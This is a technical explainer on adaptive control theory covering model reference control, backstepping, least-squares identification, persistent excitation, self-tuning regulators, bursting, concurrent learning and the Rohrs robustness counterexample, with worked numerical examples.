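dxₘ/dt = −2xₘ + 2r + L·e

for some positive L, and the same V now falls at the rate (2 + L)·e². The model moves towards the plant, or in their phrase "meets the closed-loop system half-way," so the adaptation has less of a gap to close. In their simulations this removed the oscillations. It works partly by moving the target, though. If L is large, e can be small while both the plant and the model are far from the response the designer originally wanted, and Gibson and colleagues spend much of the paper limiting that departure.

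Karafyllis and colleagues change the control input instead. They add a damping term that gets stronger as the parameter estimate grows. This brings the state into a neighborhood of zero within a time that depends only on its initial distance from zero. The neighborhood is larger when the unknown parameter is larger, but it shrinks to a point if the designer knows a bound on the parameter and builds it into the damping term. Without such a bound, there is again no guaranteed time limit for the state to get from the neighborhood to zero. They explain that there is too little excitation near zero to learn from, so learning can't speed up this final convergence.

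### Plants with several states

Most plants need more than one number to describe their state. Let x and b be columns of n numbers and A an n-by-n matrix, and write the plant and the reference model as

dx/dt = A·x + b·u

dxₘ/dt = Aₘ·xₘ + bₘ·r

where A and b are unknown and Aₘ is stable. The controller is u = θᵀx + q·r, with one adjustable gain in θ for each state and one more, q, for the command. There must be ideal values θ* and q* that make the plant behave exactly like the model:

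A + b·θ*ᵀ = Aₘ and b·q* = bₘ

This is the matching condition. The designer doesn't have to know θ* and q*, but they have to exist.

The proof then goes through much as before. Choose a positive definite matrix Q (one for which eᵀQe is positive unless e is zero) and solve AₘᵀP + P·Aₘ = −Q for P, which is always possible because Aₘ is stable. The update rules are

dθ/dt = −sign(q*)·Γ·(eᵀP·bₘ)·x

dq/dt = −sign(q*)·γ·(eᵀP·bₘ)·r

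where Γ and γ are adaptation gains. The number eᵀP·bₘ replaces the scalar error. It weights the n separate errors according to how they affect the energy that the input can change. Taking V as eᵀPe plus suitably weighted squares of the gain errors gives dV/dt = −eᵀQe, and Barbalat's lemma again brings e to zero.

Matching is a real restriction. Take a cart on a spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

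dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −s·x₁ − c·x₂ + b·u

The unknown stiffness s, friction c and motor strength b all appear in the same line as u, so the right gains can cancel or rescale them all. If the first line also had an unknown term, such as w·x₁, no choice of gains could remove it, because u doesn't appear in that line. Vernade and colleagues compare matching to "realizability" in reinforcement learning, the assumption that the program can represent an optimal policy.

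They also simulate a plant much like the cart. Halfway through the run, its damping coefficient drops from 10 to 0.1, and the sluggish system starts to oscillate. The reference model has a natural frequency ten times the plant's and no overshoot. Matching it requires the velocity gain to go from 0 to −19.8, while the ideal values of the other gains don't change. The adaptive controller adjusts quickly and keeps tracking. The simulation has no disturbances, so it illustrates the theorem only under the conditions the theorem requires.

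### What the proof assumes

If the controller can measure only an output y, and not the whole state, it needs filters that stand in for the missing measurements, and the list of conditions gets longer. The classical results for linear plants assume the following:

- The equations have the right structure, and the designer knows their order (the number of states).
- The unknown parameters are constant, and each one multiplies a signal that the controller can measure or compute.
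- The designer knows the sign of the input's effect.
- The designer knows the relative degree, the number of integrations between the input and the output. For the cart, it is one if the output is velocity and two if it is position.
- The plant's zeros are stable. The controller works partly by canceling the plant's own dynamics, and if it canceled an unstable part, that part would keep growing inside the plant while the output looked fine.
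- There are no disturbances and no unmodeled dynamics.

If the sign assumption is wrong, adaptation can make the state grow faster than it would without control, as the scalar example shows. Suppose the actuator's wiring is reversed, so that the plant is really dx/dt = x − u. With r = 0, the controller's u = −k·x now gives dx/dt = (1 + k)·x, and the update dk/dt = x² raises k, which speeds up the growth. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), so the state goes to infinity at t = 1 second. Without control, it would grow exponentially and reach only 2.7 by then.

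The relative degree matters because the simple update rule works only if a change in the gains shows up in the output error without too much lag. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that with one integration between input and output, a suitable reference model lets the designer use a rule almost identical to the ones above. With two or more, the designer has to add a correction to the error signal or use a more elaborate update that also supplies derivatives of the gains.

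Researchers have since weakened several of these assumptions. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Nussbaum (1983) with removing the need to know the sign, and describe a later design that needs the relative degree but not the order. They add that some of these extensions have drawbacks, including very high gains, a need for persistent excitation and more computation.

The proof doesn't fully apply to a controller that runs on a computer, because the cancellation that gives dV/dt = −2e² is exact only in continuous time. Vernade and colleagues note that if the controller updates in steps, extra terms appear that depend on the step size and the adaptation gain. Proofs for that case typically require small adaptation gains or modified update rules, so a designer can't simply make g as large as one might infer from the table.

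### Backstepping

Many nonlinear plants fail the matching condition. A small example is

dx₁/dt = x₂ + θ·x₁²

dx₂/dt = u

with θ unknown. The input appears in the second line and the unknown in the first, so u can't cancel θ·x₁² directly. In 1990, Kanellakopoulos, Kokotovic and Marino, in *Robust Adaptive Nonlinear Control Under Extended Matching Conditions*, worked with a weaker condition that allows this kind of gap, with one integration between the unknown and the input. Adaptive backstepping then removed the limit on the size of the gap for a broad class of plants. Kanellakopoulos and Kokotovic, in *Systematic Design of Adaptive Controllers for Feedback Linearizable Systems*, set out an early version, and Krstic, Kanellakopoulos and Kokotovic (1995), in *Nonlinear and Adaptive Control Design*, turned the method into a textbook.

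The trick is to start with the first line and pretend that x₂ is the input. If the designer could set x₂ freely, a good choice would be

α = −x₁ − θ̂·x₁²

where θ̂ is the current estimate of θ. With θ̂ correct, the first line would become dx₁/dt = −x₁, and x₁ would decay.

But x₂ is a state and can't jump to α. So the designer defines the gap z = x₂ − α and steps back to the second line, where the real input can drive z to zero. To do that, u has to account for the movement of α, which changes as x₁ and θ̂ change. The energy includes the state, the gap and the parameter error:

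V = x₁²/2 + z²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2g)

Differentiating V and collecting the terms that contain the unknown error θ − θ̂, just as in the scalar case, shows that they cancel if

dθ̂/dt = g·x₁²·[x₁ + (1 + 2θ̂·x₁)·z]

The designer then chooses u to deal with everything else:

u = −x₁ − z − (1 + 2θ̂·x₁)·(x₂ + θ̂·x₁²) − x₁²·dθ̂/dt

This leaves dV/dt = −x₁² − z². By the same argument as before, x₁ and z go to zero, and therefore so does x₂. This holds for any θ and any starting point, though θ̂ may again settle at the wrong value.

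The designer can't choose the update for θ̂ until the last step. The first line alone would give dθ̂/dt = g·x₁³, but θ also affects how α changes, so the second line adds another term containing θ. Early versions of the method kept a separate estimate of θ for each step. Later versions, including the one here, combine the contributions into a single update.

For a longer chain, the designer repeats the step, treating each state as the input to the line before it until the real u appears. This requires strict-feedback form, in which each line may contain only its own state, the earlier states and the next state, which stands in for an input. The factor multiplying that next state must never be zero. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) describes the appeal as turning one nonlinear problem into a group of simple ones that the designer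 solves in sequence.

The formulas grow quickly, however, because each step differentiates the control law from the step before. With only two states, u already contains the estimate, its rate of change and products of both states. With a third state, the designer would have to differentiate that whole expression. Even so, Annaswamy and Fradkov counted more than a thousand papers from 2011 to 2020 that used backstepping in adaptive control.

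## When does the controller find the true parameters?

In several examples so far, the tracking error went to zero while the gains settled at the wrong values. To find the true parameters, the controller needs data in which each unknown has its own visible effect, but a controller that is working well tends not to produce such data.

### Identification as regression

Engineers call the search for a plant's parameters identification. For most plants in adaptive control, it is a form of linear regression. Take a plant that a computer measures and controls in steps:

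y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1)

Here y is the measured output, e is random noise, and a and b are unknown. Åström (2020) simulates a plant like this with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Collect the measured signals in a list φ(t) = (y(t), u(t)), called the regressor, and the unknowns in θ = (a, b). The plant is then

y(t+1) = φ(t)ᵀθ + e(t+1)

or output equals regressor times unknown parameters plus noise. Larger plants only have longer lists. For a third-order plant, φ holds the last three outputs and the last three inputs, and θ has six entries.

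Each step gives one equation for the unknowns. Without noise, two steps with linearly independent regressors would determine a and b. With noise, the equations are slightly inconsistent, so the estimator chooses the θ̂ that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors.

### Recursive least squares

Refitting all the data at every step would take more and more memory and time. Recursive least squares instead corrects the previous estimate, using only the newest measurement and a matrix P that summarizes the earlier ones:

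1. error = y(t+1) − φᵀθ̂
2. K = P·φ / (1 + φᵀPφ)
3. new θ̂ = θ̂ + K × error
4. new P = P − K·φᵀP

Lines 1 and 3 have the form of the update rule in the first section. Line 2 uses P in place of a fixed adaptation gain, which makes the corrections larger where the uncertainty is larger. Line 4 reduces the uncertainty in the direction that the regressor has just tested. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, give an equivalent form of line 4 that is easier to interpret: the inverse of P grows by φφᵀ at each step. The inverse is therefore a running total of the information collected. (Many versions also discount old data, so that the estimates can follow parameters that change.)

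For example, suppose there is no noise, both estimates start at zero, and P starts at 100 times the identity matrix, which expresses very little confidence in those estimates. Suppose also that the input has been 1 for so long that the output rests at 5. The regressor is then (5, 1), and the next output is again 5. One update moves the estimates to (0.96, 0.19). These predict an output of almost exactly 5, but the true values are (0.9, 0.5). More steps with the same input change the estimates very little, because every pair with 5â + b̂ = 5 fits the data.

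If the input is then zero for one step, the output falls to 4.5 instead of the predicted 4.81, and the update moves the estimates to (0.90, 0.49). One step with a different input is enough to correct them. The correction can be this large because the first update cut the uncertainty in P along the direction (5, 1) from 100 to 0.04 but left it at 100 in the perpendicular direction.

### Persistent excitation

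Persistent excitation is the condition that rules out untested directions. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a number m > 0 such that, for every starting time k,

φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ + φ(k+1)φ(k+1)ᵀ + … + φ(k+N−1)φ(k+N−1)ᵀ ≥ m·I

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for any direction v of length 1 in parameter space, the squares of v·φ add up to at least m within the window. With the constant input above, v·φ is zero for v proportional to (1, −5), so the condition fails however long the window is. If the condition holds and there is no noise, P shrinks to zero and the estimates converge to the true parameters.

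According to *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026), the same condition is called identifiability in statistics and strong convexity in optimization. Strong convexity means that the squared error has a single lowest point and curves upward from it in every direction.

The more unknown parameters a plant has, the more the input must vary. Once a stable linear plant has settled, a constant input reveals only one combination of the parameters. A sinusoid reveals two, because the response differs from the input in both size and timing. A plant with 2n unknowns therefore generally needs n different frequencies. For the aircraft in the first section, a sinusoidal roll command would be enough to separate the two gains, which a constant command couldn't do.

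Oveissi and Goel tested the rule on a simulated third-order plant with six unknowns. An input of two sinusoids left a permanent parameter error, as the rule predicts. When they added white noise, which contains all frequencies, to the same input, the error went to zero.

An engineer can't easily check the condition during operation, because it has to hold in every future window and the regressor contains outputs that the plant hasn't produced yet. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (2026) calls it difficult to verify in practice, particularly for nonlinear systems. In the noise-free case, the prediction error goes to zero even when the condition fails, so small errors aren't evidence that the estimates are right. The estimates may also settle on wrong values. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) proves that, for a class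 of noisy plants, they converge without any excitation to a fixed point, "though probably not" the true one.

### Why good control stops the learning

A controller that holds the output constant also holds the regressor constant. Feedback causes another problem even when noise keeps the output moving, because an input u = −k·y carries no information that isn't already in the output.

With k = 0.2, the same plant has the closed loop y(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2)·y(t) = 0.8·y(t), plus noise. A plant with a = 1 and b = 1 would behave identically under this controller, and so would one with a = 0.8 and b = 0, where the input has no effect. The data determine only a − 0.2b. In Åström's simulation with this feedback, the estimates don't converge. Similarly, for plants with several states, *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) says that observing the state under a fixed linear feedback can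 at best reveal the closed-loop matrix, not its separate parts.

Irregular feedback helps the controller find the true parameters. When Åström based the input on the previous output instead of the current one, the estimates approached the true values, though slowly. Changing the gain also works. Data with k = 0.2 give a − 0.2b = 0.8, data with k = 0.6 give a − 0.6b = 0.6, and solving the two equations gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. An adaptive controller changes its gain while it learns, so it provides some of this variation early on, but the variation fades as the gain settles.

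### The self-tuning regulator

A controller may not need the true parameters. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analyzed a simple form of indirect adaptation. At each step, the regulator fits a model by least squares, redesigns the controller as if the model were exact, and applies it. The controller is designed to minimize the variance of the output, which is a natural goal in a paper mill, where every sheet should be equally thick.

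The surprise came when the noise had memory. Suppose the plant is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + e(t+1) + c·e(t)

with c between −1 and 1, so that each random shock still has some effect one step later. Least squares now gives a biased estimate of a. The regressor y(t) contains e(t), which also affects the next output directly, and the fit attributes that effect to y(t). One might expect the biased estimate to give a poor controller, but it gives the best one.

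Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, shows why with an example much like this one. The regulator fits the model y(t+1) = â·y(t) + u(t), which ignores the noise's memory, and then sets u = −â·y. The argument runs as follows:

- Least squares chooses â so that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the regressor, y(t).
- The controller makes the predicted output zero, so the prediction error is the output itself.
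- Once â has settled, each output must therefore be uncorrelated with the one before it.
- The real loop is y(t+1) = (a − â)·y(t) + e(t+1) + c·e(t). Its successive outputs are uncorrelated only if a − â equals −c or −1/c, and the second value makes the loop unstable.

That leaves â = a + c, which gives the output y(t) = e(t). No controller can do better, because e(t) cannot be predicted from measurements made before time t.

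With a = 0.9 and c = −0.5, the estimate settles at 0.4. If the regulator used the true value of 0.9, the output would be e(t+1) − 0.5·e(t), with 25% more variance. The error in the estimate exactly compensates for the noise term missing from the model. This works only for the purpose the regulator was designed for, and 0.4 is badly wrong as a prediction of what the plant would do with no control.

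According to Åström (2020), two groups had found this behavior independently in simulations published in 1970. The 1973 theorem covers general linear plants, but it assumes that the estimates converge. Lennart Ljung later derived differential equations that approximate the path of the estimates. He used them to prove convergence in some cases and to construct examples in which the estimates never converge. In 1980, Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines proved that the signals stay bounded and the regulator reaches minimum variance. Their proof makes much the same assumptions as the classical results in the previous section, with a known time delay in place of the known relative degree.

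The simplest self-tuner took no more than 30 lines of FORTRAN. By 1975, one had been steering a supertanker for over a year. Åström wrote that the most common mistake was to apply a self-tuner to a control design that wouldn't have worked even with known parameters.

### When a correct prediction hides a wrong model

Wrong estimates don't always cancel out this way. *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) studies systems that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the control action and an unknown parameter. The designer has a finite list of candidate values and a prepared controller for each. At every step, the adaptive controller picks the candidate that best explains the data so far and applies the matching controller.

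The choice of candidate parameters provably converges, but not necessarily to the true parameters. The final candidate correctly predicts how the real system behaves under the controller designed for it. It may be wrong about every other controller, including the best one, and the system never tries those.

On a linear plant, wrong estimates can persist and lead to a suboptimal controller. Let y(t+1) = 0.69·y(t) + 0.5·u(t) plus noise, and suppose the designer wants to minimize the average of y² + u². The best controller is u = −0.38·y. Now suppose the estimates are â = 1 and b̂ = 1. The best controller for the estimated plant is u = −0.62·y, and the predicted closed loop is y(t+1) = 0.38·y(t) plus noise. The real closed loop is the same, because 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.38. The wrong estimates therefore predict y(t+1) as well as the true parameters would, so the data give no reason to change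 them, and the average of y² + u² stays about 6% above its minimum.

The same wrong estimates would have done no harm if the designer had only asked for a closed loop of 0.38·y(t), because the real loop matches the predicted one, which meets the specification by design. Wrong estimates do harm when the right controller depends on something that can't be determined from the closed-loop data. In this example, that is the strength of the input, which determines whether a given amount of control effort is worthwhile.

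### Bursting

Unconstrained parameter estimates can also drift until the control loop becomes unstable. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) describes bursting, in which a system runs well for days, briefly goes unstable, and then recovers by itself.

A small example contains the whole cycle. The plant is

dy/dt + c·y = b·u

with true values b = c = 1. The designer wants deviations to die out like e^(−3t), which means a closed-loop pole at −3. (A pole is the exponent's rate, and a positive one means growth.) The feedback gain that achieves this is k = (3 − ĉ)/b̂. With correct estimates, k = 2 and the pole is where it should be.

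While the command is constant, y and u are constant and equal, so the data determine only the ratio b̂/ĉ, which must be 1. The estimates (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.1, −0.1) all fit. Noise can therefore push the estimates along the line b̂ = ĉ without causing lasting prediction error. If both estimates equal s, the actual pole is at −3/s. As s shrinks from 1 towards zero, the loop gets faster and appears to work well, at least on a plant without lag. If an update then carries s across zero to −0.1, the gain becomes −31 and the pole jumps to +30, so any deviation grows tenfold in less than a tenth of a second.

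The instability produces the missing data. During the burst, u deviates 31 times as far as y, and y grows at a rate of 30, so the estimates must satisfy 31b̂ − ĉ = 30. Together with b̂ = ĉ, this gives b̂ = ĉ = 1. The estimates are correct again, so the controller stabilizes the plant. The signals then settle, and the estimates can start to drift again.

Plain recursive least squares is less prone to this because its corrections shrink as information accumulates. The risk is greater for estimators that stay responsive in order to follow a changing plant.

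Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that without excitation conditions, arbitrarily small disturbances can cause large bursts in a wide class of estimators. Suppose an estimate is wrong by 10 and the regressor has shrunk to 0.001. A disturbance of 0.01 can then make the wrong value fit perfectly. When the regressor returns to 1, the prediction error is 10. The size of the worst burst depends on how far the estimate can drift and how large the signals can get, and it does not shrink to zero as the disturbance does. Tsakalis therefore attributed bursting to the goal of minimizing prediction error rather than to any particular update rule.

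An error in the model's structure can cause bursting without any noise. In Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, the plant is y(t+1) = 1.5·y(t) + u(t) plus a constant offset that the model leaves out, and the target output is 1. The output can stay exactly at its target only if the estimate of 1.5 is too high by the size of the offset. With Åström's adaptation settings, a linear calculation shows that this equilibrium is stable up to an offset of about 0.95. With a larger offset, the output starts to swing, the swings give the estimator better data, and the estimate moves back down before it drifts up again.

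### Stopping, testing and remembering

One remedy is to stop adapting when the signals no longer vary enough, or when the error is too small to distinguish from noise. This keeps the parameter estimates from drifting, but the controller can't follow changes in the plant while adaptation is off. Tsakalis proved that stopping whenever the error is small doesn't rule out bursts if the true parameters change slowly.

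Another remedy is to add a test signal to the input. This disturbs the plant, so designers would like to reduce it once the controller has learned enough. Tying its size to the prediction error is unsafe, because that error can be small while the estimates are wrong. Oveissi and Goel use the largest eigenvalue p of the matrix P instead, which measures the uncertainty in the least-tested direction:

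size of test signal = initial size × (p / initial p)^β, with β between 0 and 1

When β = 0.8 and p falls by a factor of 100, the test signal falls by a factor of about 40. Because the signal fades more slowly than the uncertainty, it always provides enough information for the next reduction. For stable plants with constant parameters and no measurement noise, it has been proved that the signal and the parameter error both go to zero with probability one. But p never rises, so the test signal wouldn't return if the plant later changed.

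Concurrent learning avoids the need for constant variation by reusing old data. Chowdhary and Johnson (2010), in *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation*, add a second term to the usual update:

g × the sum over stored points of φⱼ·(yⱼ − φⱼᵀθ̂)

Each stored point consists of a regressor φⱼ and the output yⱼ that followed it. The controller recalculates the prediction errors for these points with its current estimates. If the stored regressors cover every direction, a wrong estimate always produces an error for at least one stored point, even while the plant is at rest. In the bursting example, a few points stored when the command changed would stop the estimates from sliding along the line.

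The controller can check this condition because, unlike persistent excitation, it concerns data the controller already has. Chowdhary's thesis from the same year reports flight tests on unmanned aircraft. It notes that traditional adaptive controllers often improve little when they repeat a command, because they use each measurement once and discard it.

The choice of stored points affects how fast the controller learns. For the plant with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the regressors (5, 1) and (5, 0) are enough, but they are nearly parallel. Replacing (5, 0) with (0, 1), the regressor from when the input was first switched on, nearly doubles the convergence rate in the slowest direction. Chowdhary and Johnson, in *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning*, automate this by recording points that improve coverage of the weakest direction. Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues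 (2026), in *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States*, use a similar rule that replaces a stored point only if the improvement exceeds a set margin.

For continuous-time plants, the original method needs the state's rate of change, which sensors usually don't measure. Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015), in *Integral Concurrent Learning*, instead integrate the plant's equation over a short interval. For dx/dt = a·x + u, the change in x over the interval equals a times the integral of x, plus the integral of u. The controller can calculate this change and both integrals from measurements.

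*Concurrent Learning-Based Inertial Parameter Estimation and Control of Quadrotors* (Thapa and Bai, 2026) applies the integral version to a simulated drone whose payload shifts its center of mass 1.6 cm from its geometric center. The controller initially estimates the mass at 2.6 kg, but the true mass is about 3.7 kg. Hovering is enough to learn the mass and the offset, but learning the three moments of inertia, which measure resistance to rotation, requires rotation about all three axes. The drone hovers for 2.5 seconds and then flies a curved path. By 3.5 seconds, the estimates of all three moments of inertia are within 1% of the true values.

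They also ran a version that assumed the offset was zero. Its inertia estimates settled too, but one was about 90% too high and another about 60% too low. Rich data can't correct a model that lacks the right term, and the estimates of the other parameters absorb the error. The simulation had no wind or drag, and the offset was fixed. If the payload moved, the stored data would no longer match the drone, and Thapa and Bai leave removing outdated data to future work.

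With noise, stored data can't give exact convergence in general. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (Wang, Baldi and van Waarde, 2026) combines recorded and live data and proves that the gains converge to approximately the right values. It also gives a formula for the remaining mismatch in terms of the noise, and a condition on the noise level that guarantees the final loop is stable.

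They also prove that without noise, the controller can find the right gains even when the data don't identify the plant uniquely. For example, suppose the designer wants the output of the plant with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 to halve at each step, and the record contains one step in which it did, from 1 to 0.5, with an input of −0.8. Then u = −0.8·y is the right controller, although infinitely many values of a and b are consistent with that step.

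## Why did controllers with stability proofs still fail?

The classic stability proofs leave out disturbances and unmodeled dynamics, which every real plant has. A controller that can handle either one alone may fail when they occur together. The failure can take hours to appear, and until then the controller may seem to be improving.

### Four hours of good service

Take the plant dx/dt = x + u from the third section, with u = −k·x and the update dk/dt = g·x². Without disturbances, k settles at a constant value. Now add a constant disturbance d, such as a steady wind:

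dx/dt = (1 − k)·x + d

Once k is well above 1, the feedback holds the state near x = d/(k − 1). Since x isn't zero, x² isn't either, and k keeps rising. Putting this value of x into the update gives dk/dt = g·d²/(k − 1)², so that approximately

k − 1 = (3·g·d²·t)^(1/3)

With g = 1 and d = 1, the gain is about 13 after ten minutes, 23 after an hour and 36 after four hours. Over the same period, the state shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03, so an operator would see steadily improving control.

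On the ideal plant, the drift would be harmless, because every gain above 1 is stable. But suppose the actuator has two small lags that the designer left out of the model, each with a time constant of 0.05 seconds. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the loop is then stable only for gains between 1 and about 36. After roughly four hours the gain passes that limit, and the state begins to oscillate about three times a second. The update can't lower the gain, because x² is never negative, so the growing oscillation pushes it further past the limit.

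A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is proportional to 1/(g·d²), so with d = 0.1 the loop would run for about 17 days before failing.

The disturbance breaks one step of the proof, because the Lyapunov function V now changes at the rate −2x² + d·x instead of −2x². For positive d, this rate is positive whenever x is between 0 and d/2. The state enters that range as k passes the ideal gain of 3, and V increases from then on.

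The feedback gain can drift even if the state goes to zero. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs a bounded disturbance that fades over time and makes the state decay like (1 + t)^(−5/12). This decay is too slow for the integral of x² to stay finite, so the feedback gain never stops growing. With an adaptation gain of 10, it reaches about 190 after 5,000 seconds.

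### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) made the best-known criticism of the proofs in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They examined a wide class of algorithms, including model reference controllers and the self-tuning regulator, and objected to the assumption that the designer knows the plant's relative degree or exact delay, because a physical plant always has fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

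Their main argument is about the adaptive part of the loop, which multiplies the error by a measured signal, integrates the product to get a gain, and multiplies that gain by the signal again to get a control input. Suppose the error is a·sin ωt and the signal is b + c·sin ωt. The product contains a·c·sin² ωt, which averages a·c/2, so the integral grows steadily. The control input then contains an oscillation with amplitude a·c²·t/2. The error stays the same size while the control input grows without limit, and in this sense the adaptation has infinite gain.

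With unmodeled dynamics, this can destabilize the loop in two ways:

- **A command at a bad frequency.** A plant responds late to fast signals, and at some frequency the response lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees. Corrections at that frequency reinforce the error. If the command contains it, the error and the adaptation's gain grow together until the loop becomes unstable. A disturbance at the same frequency has the same effect.
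- **A small persistent disturbance at any frequency, including a constant one.** The output seems to settle with a small error, but the controller's gains drift until the loop can no longer tolerate them, as in the scalar example.

They tested both on a simulated plant that the designer believes to be dy/dt = −y + 2u. The real plant also has fast dynamics, with transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229). These seem harmless because their transients fade 15 times as fast as the plant's own and hardly oscillate. The reference model is dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r. The controller is u = k_y·y + k_r·r, with both adaptation gains equal to 1 and k_y and k_r starting at −0.65 and 1.14. If k_y were held constant, it could be as low as −17 before the loop became unstable. At the starting gains, y lags r by 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second.

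The results below come from *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), a longer version that corrected errors other researchers had found in the original simulations.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | Stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
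| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | The same, after a long time |

They also tried making the fast dynamics slower and less damped, with a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The gains drifted more slowly but didn't have to drift as far to make the loop fail, so it failed after about the same time.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs." A designer can keep bad frequencies out of the commands, but disturbances will still enter the plant.

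### Was the conclusion too strong?

In the 2005 review of adaptive control failures, Anderson replied that the argument relied on treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one. The proofs guarantee stability when the designer knows the relative degree, but they don't show that a controller is unstable otherwise. Anderson also pointed out that working applications already existed. Infinite gain alone doesn't make a controller unusable. An ordinary integrator has infinite gain, because a constant input makes its output grow forever, and a large share of industrial controllers contain an integrator.

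The gain in the scalar example doesn't drift if the command is held at r = 1 instead of 0, with d still equal to 1. The state then follows the command exactly when k = 3 + d/r, so the gain settles at 4. A steady command provides enough excitation for one gain, but the controller in the Rohrs simulations adjusts two, so one combination of them can still drift.

More varied commands don't always help. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) shows that their effect depends on which frequencies carry the signals' energy. Suppose one parameter adapts slowly in a loop that is already stable. Frequencies at which the response lags by less than a quarter of a cycle help to stabilize the parameter, and those at which it lags by between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle destabilize it. Whichever group has more energy, weighted by the strength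 of the response, determines whether the parameter is stable. If the destabilizing frequencies dominate, the parameter drifts even with persistent excitation and an arbitrarily small adaptation gain. Test signals should therefore be at frequencies where the model is accurate.

So Rohrs and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the physical system "will eventually become unstable," but they were right that the algorithms had no built-in margin for error. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) cites a later proof by Georgiou and Smith that plant model errors that are arbitrarily small by a standard measure can destabilize a conventional adaptive controller.

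### What the repairs cost

Researchers responded by changing the update rule to limit the gains or damp their movement. According to Nguyen, robust adaptive control as a result no longer guarantees that the tracking error goes to zero, only that the errors and gains stay bounded.

The table shows how four repairs work on the scalar plant with g = 1. The last column is for a run that starts at x = 1 and k = 0 with no disturbance.

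| Update rule | Final gain, d = 1 | Final state, d = 1 | Final state, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Grows without limit | Shrinks until the loop fails | 0 |
| Dead zone of 0.1 | 11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Leakage of 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| e-modification of 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Projection, k at most 7 | 7 | 0.17 | 0 |

A dead zone pauses adaptation while the error is small. With a threshold of 0.1, the gain stops rising at 11, where x = 1/(k − 1) has fallen to the threshold. To choose the threshold, the designer has to know how large the disturbance can be. If d were 5, the gain would rise to 51 with the same threshold, past the limit of 36. A threshold of 0.2 would stop it at 26, but adaptation would then pause for errors up to twice as large.

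Leakage, or σ-modification, continuously pulls the gain towards zero:

dk/dt = g·(x² − 0.01k)

With d = 1, the leak balances the drift at k ≈ 5.3. The designer doesn't need an exact bound on the disturbance, and even d = 20 would leave the gain just under 36. The drawback is that the leak continues when there is no disturbance, so the gain sinks below 1, where the plant is unstable. The state then grows until x² is large enough to offset the leak, and the system eventually settles at x = 0.1 with k = 1.

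The way there is rough. In the run that starts at x = 1 and k = 0, the gain first climbs to 2.4 and the state practically vanishes. The gain then leaks away to 0.3, and after about three and a half minutes the state shoots up to 0.7. Smaller bursts follow. (On a real plant, noise would set off the first burst earlier and make it smaller.)

The e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so 0.01k becomes 0.01·|x|·k. The leak vanishes when the error does, and in the same run the state goes to zero. But the leak is also weaker when the error is small, so a disturbance of 1 drives the gain to 10.5, about twice as high as with plain leakage.

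Projection stops the update at the edge of a range the designer specifies for the gains. If a is at most 5, the ideal gain a + 2 is at most 7, so 7 is a reasonable cap. The range has to include the ideal gain, and the real plant has to tolerate every gain in it. A cap of 50 would not have prevented the failure after four hours.

Projection has a strong theoretical advantage because it bounds the gains regardless of the error. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use this bound to prove that, for linear plants with a fully measured state, all signals stay bounded from any starting state, even with some unmodeled dynamics. The wider the allowed range of gains, the milder those dynamics must be. For time delays, their condition essentially requires a plant that is stable without control, so it wouldn't cover the scalar example.

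Normalization, which the second section applied to the MIT rule, changes the update here to dk/dt = g·x²/(1 + x²). Starting from x = 100 and k = 0, without lags or disturbances, this reduces the final gain from 101 to 4.2. But it slows adaptation most when the state is large, so x peaks at 165 instead of 100. Normalization also barely reduces drift, because the divisor is almost 1 when x is 0.03.

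Slow adaptation doesn't stop the drift either. Reducing g to 0.01 extends the four hours to about 17 days, but allows the large initial transient shown in the third section. The analysis by Kokotovic and colleagues assumes that the loop is stable before adaptation starts, so it applies to fine-tuning a working controller, not to stabilizing an unstable plant.

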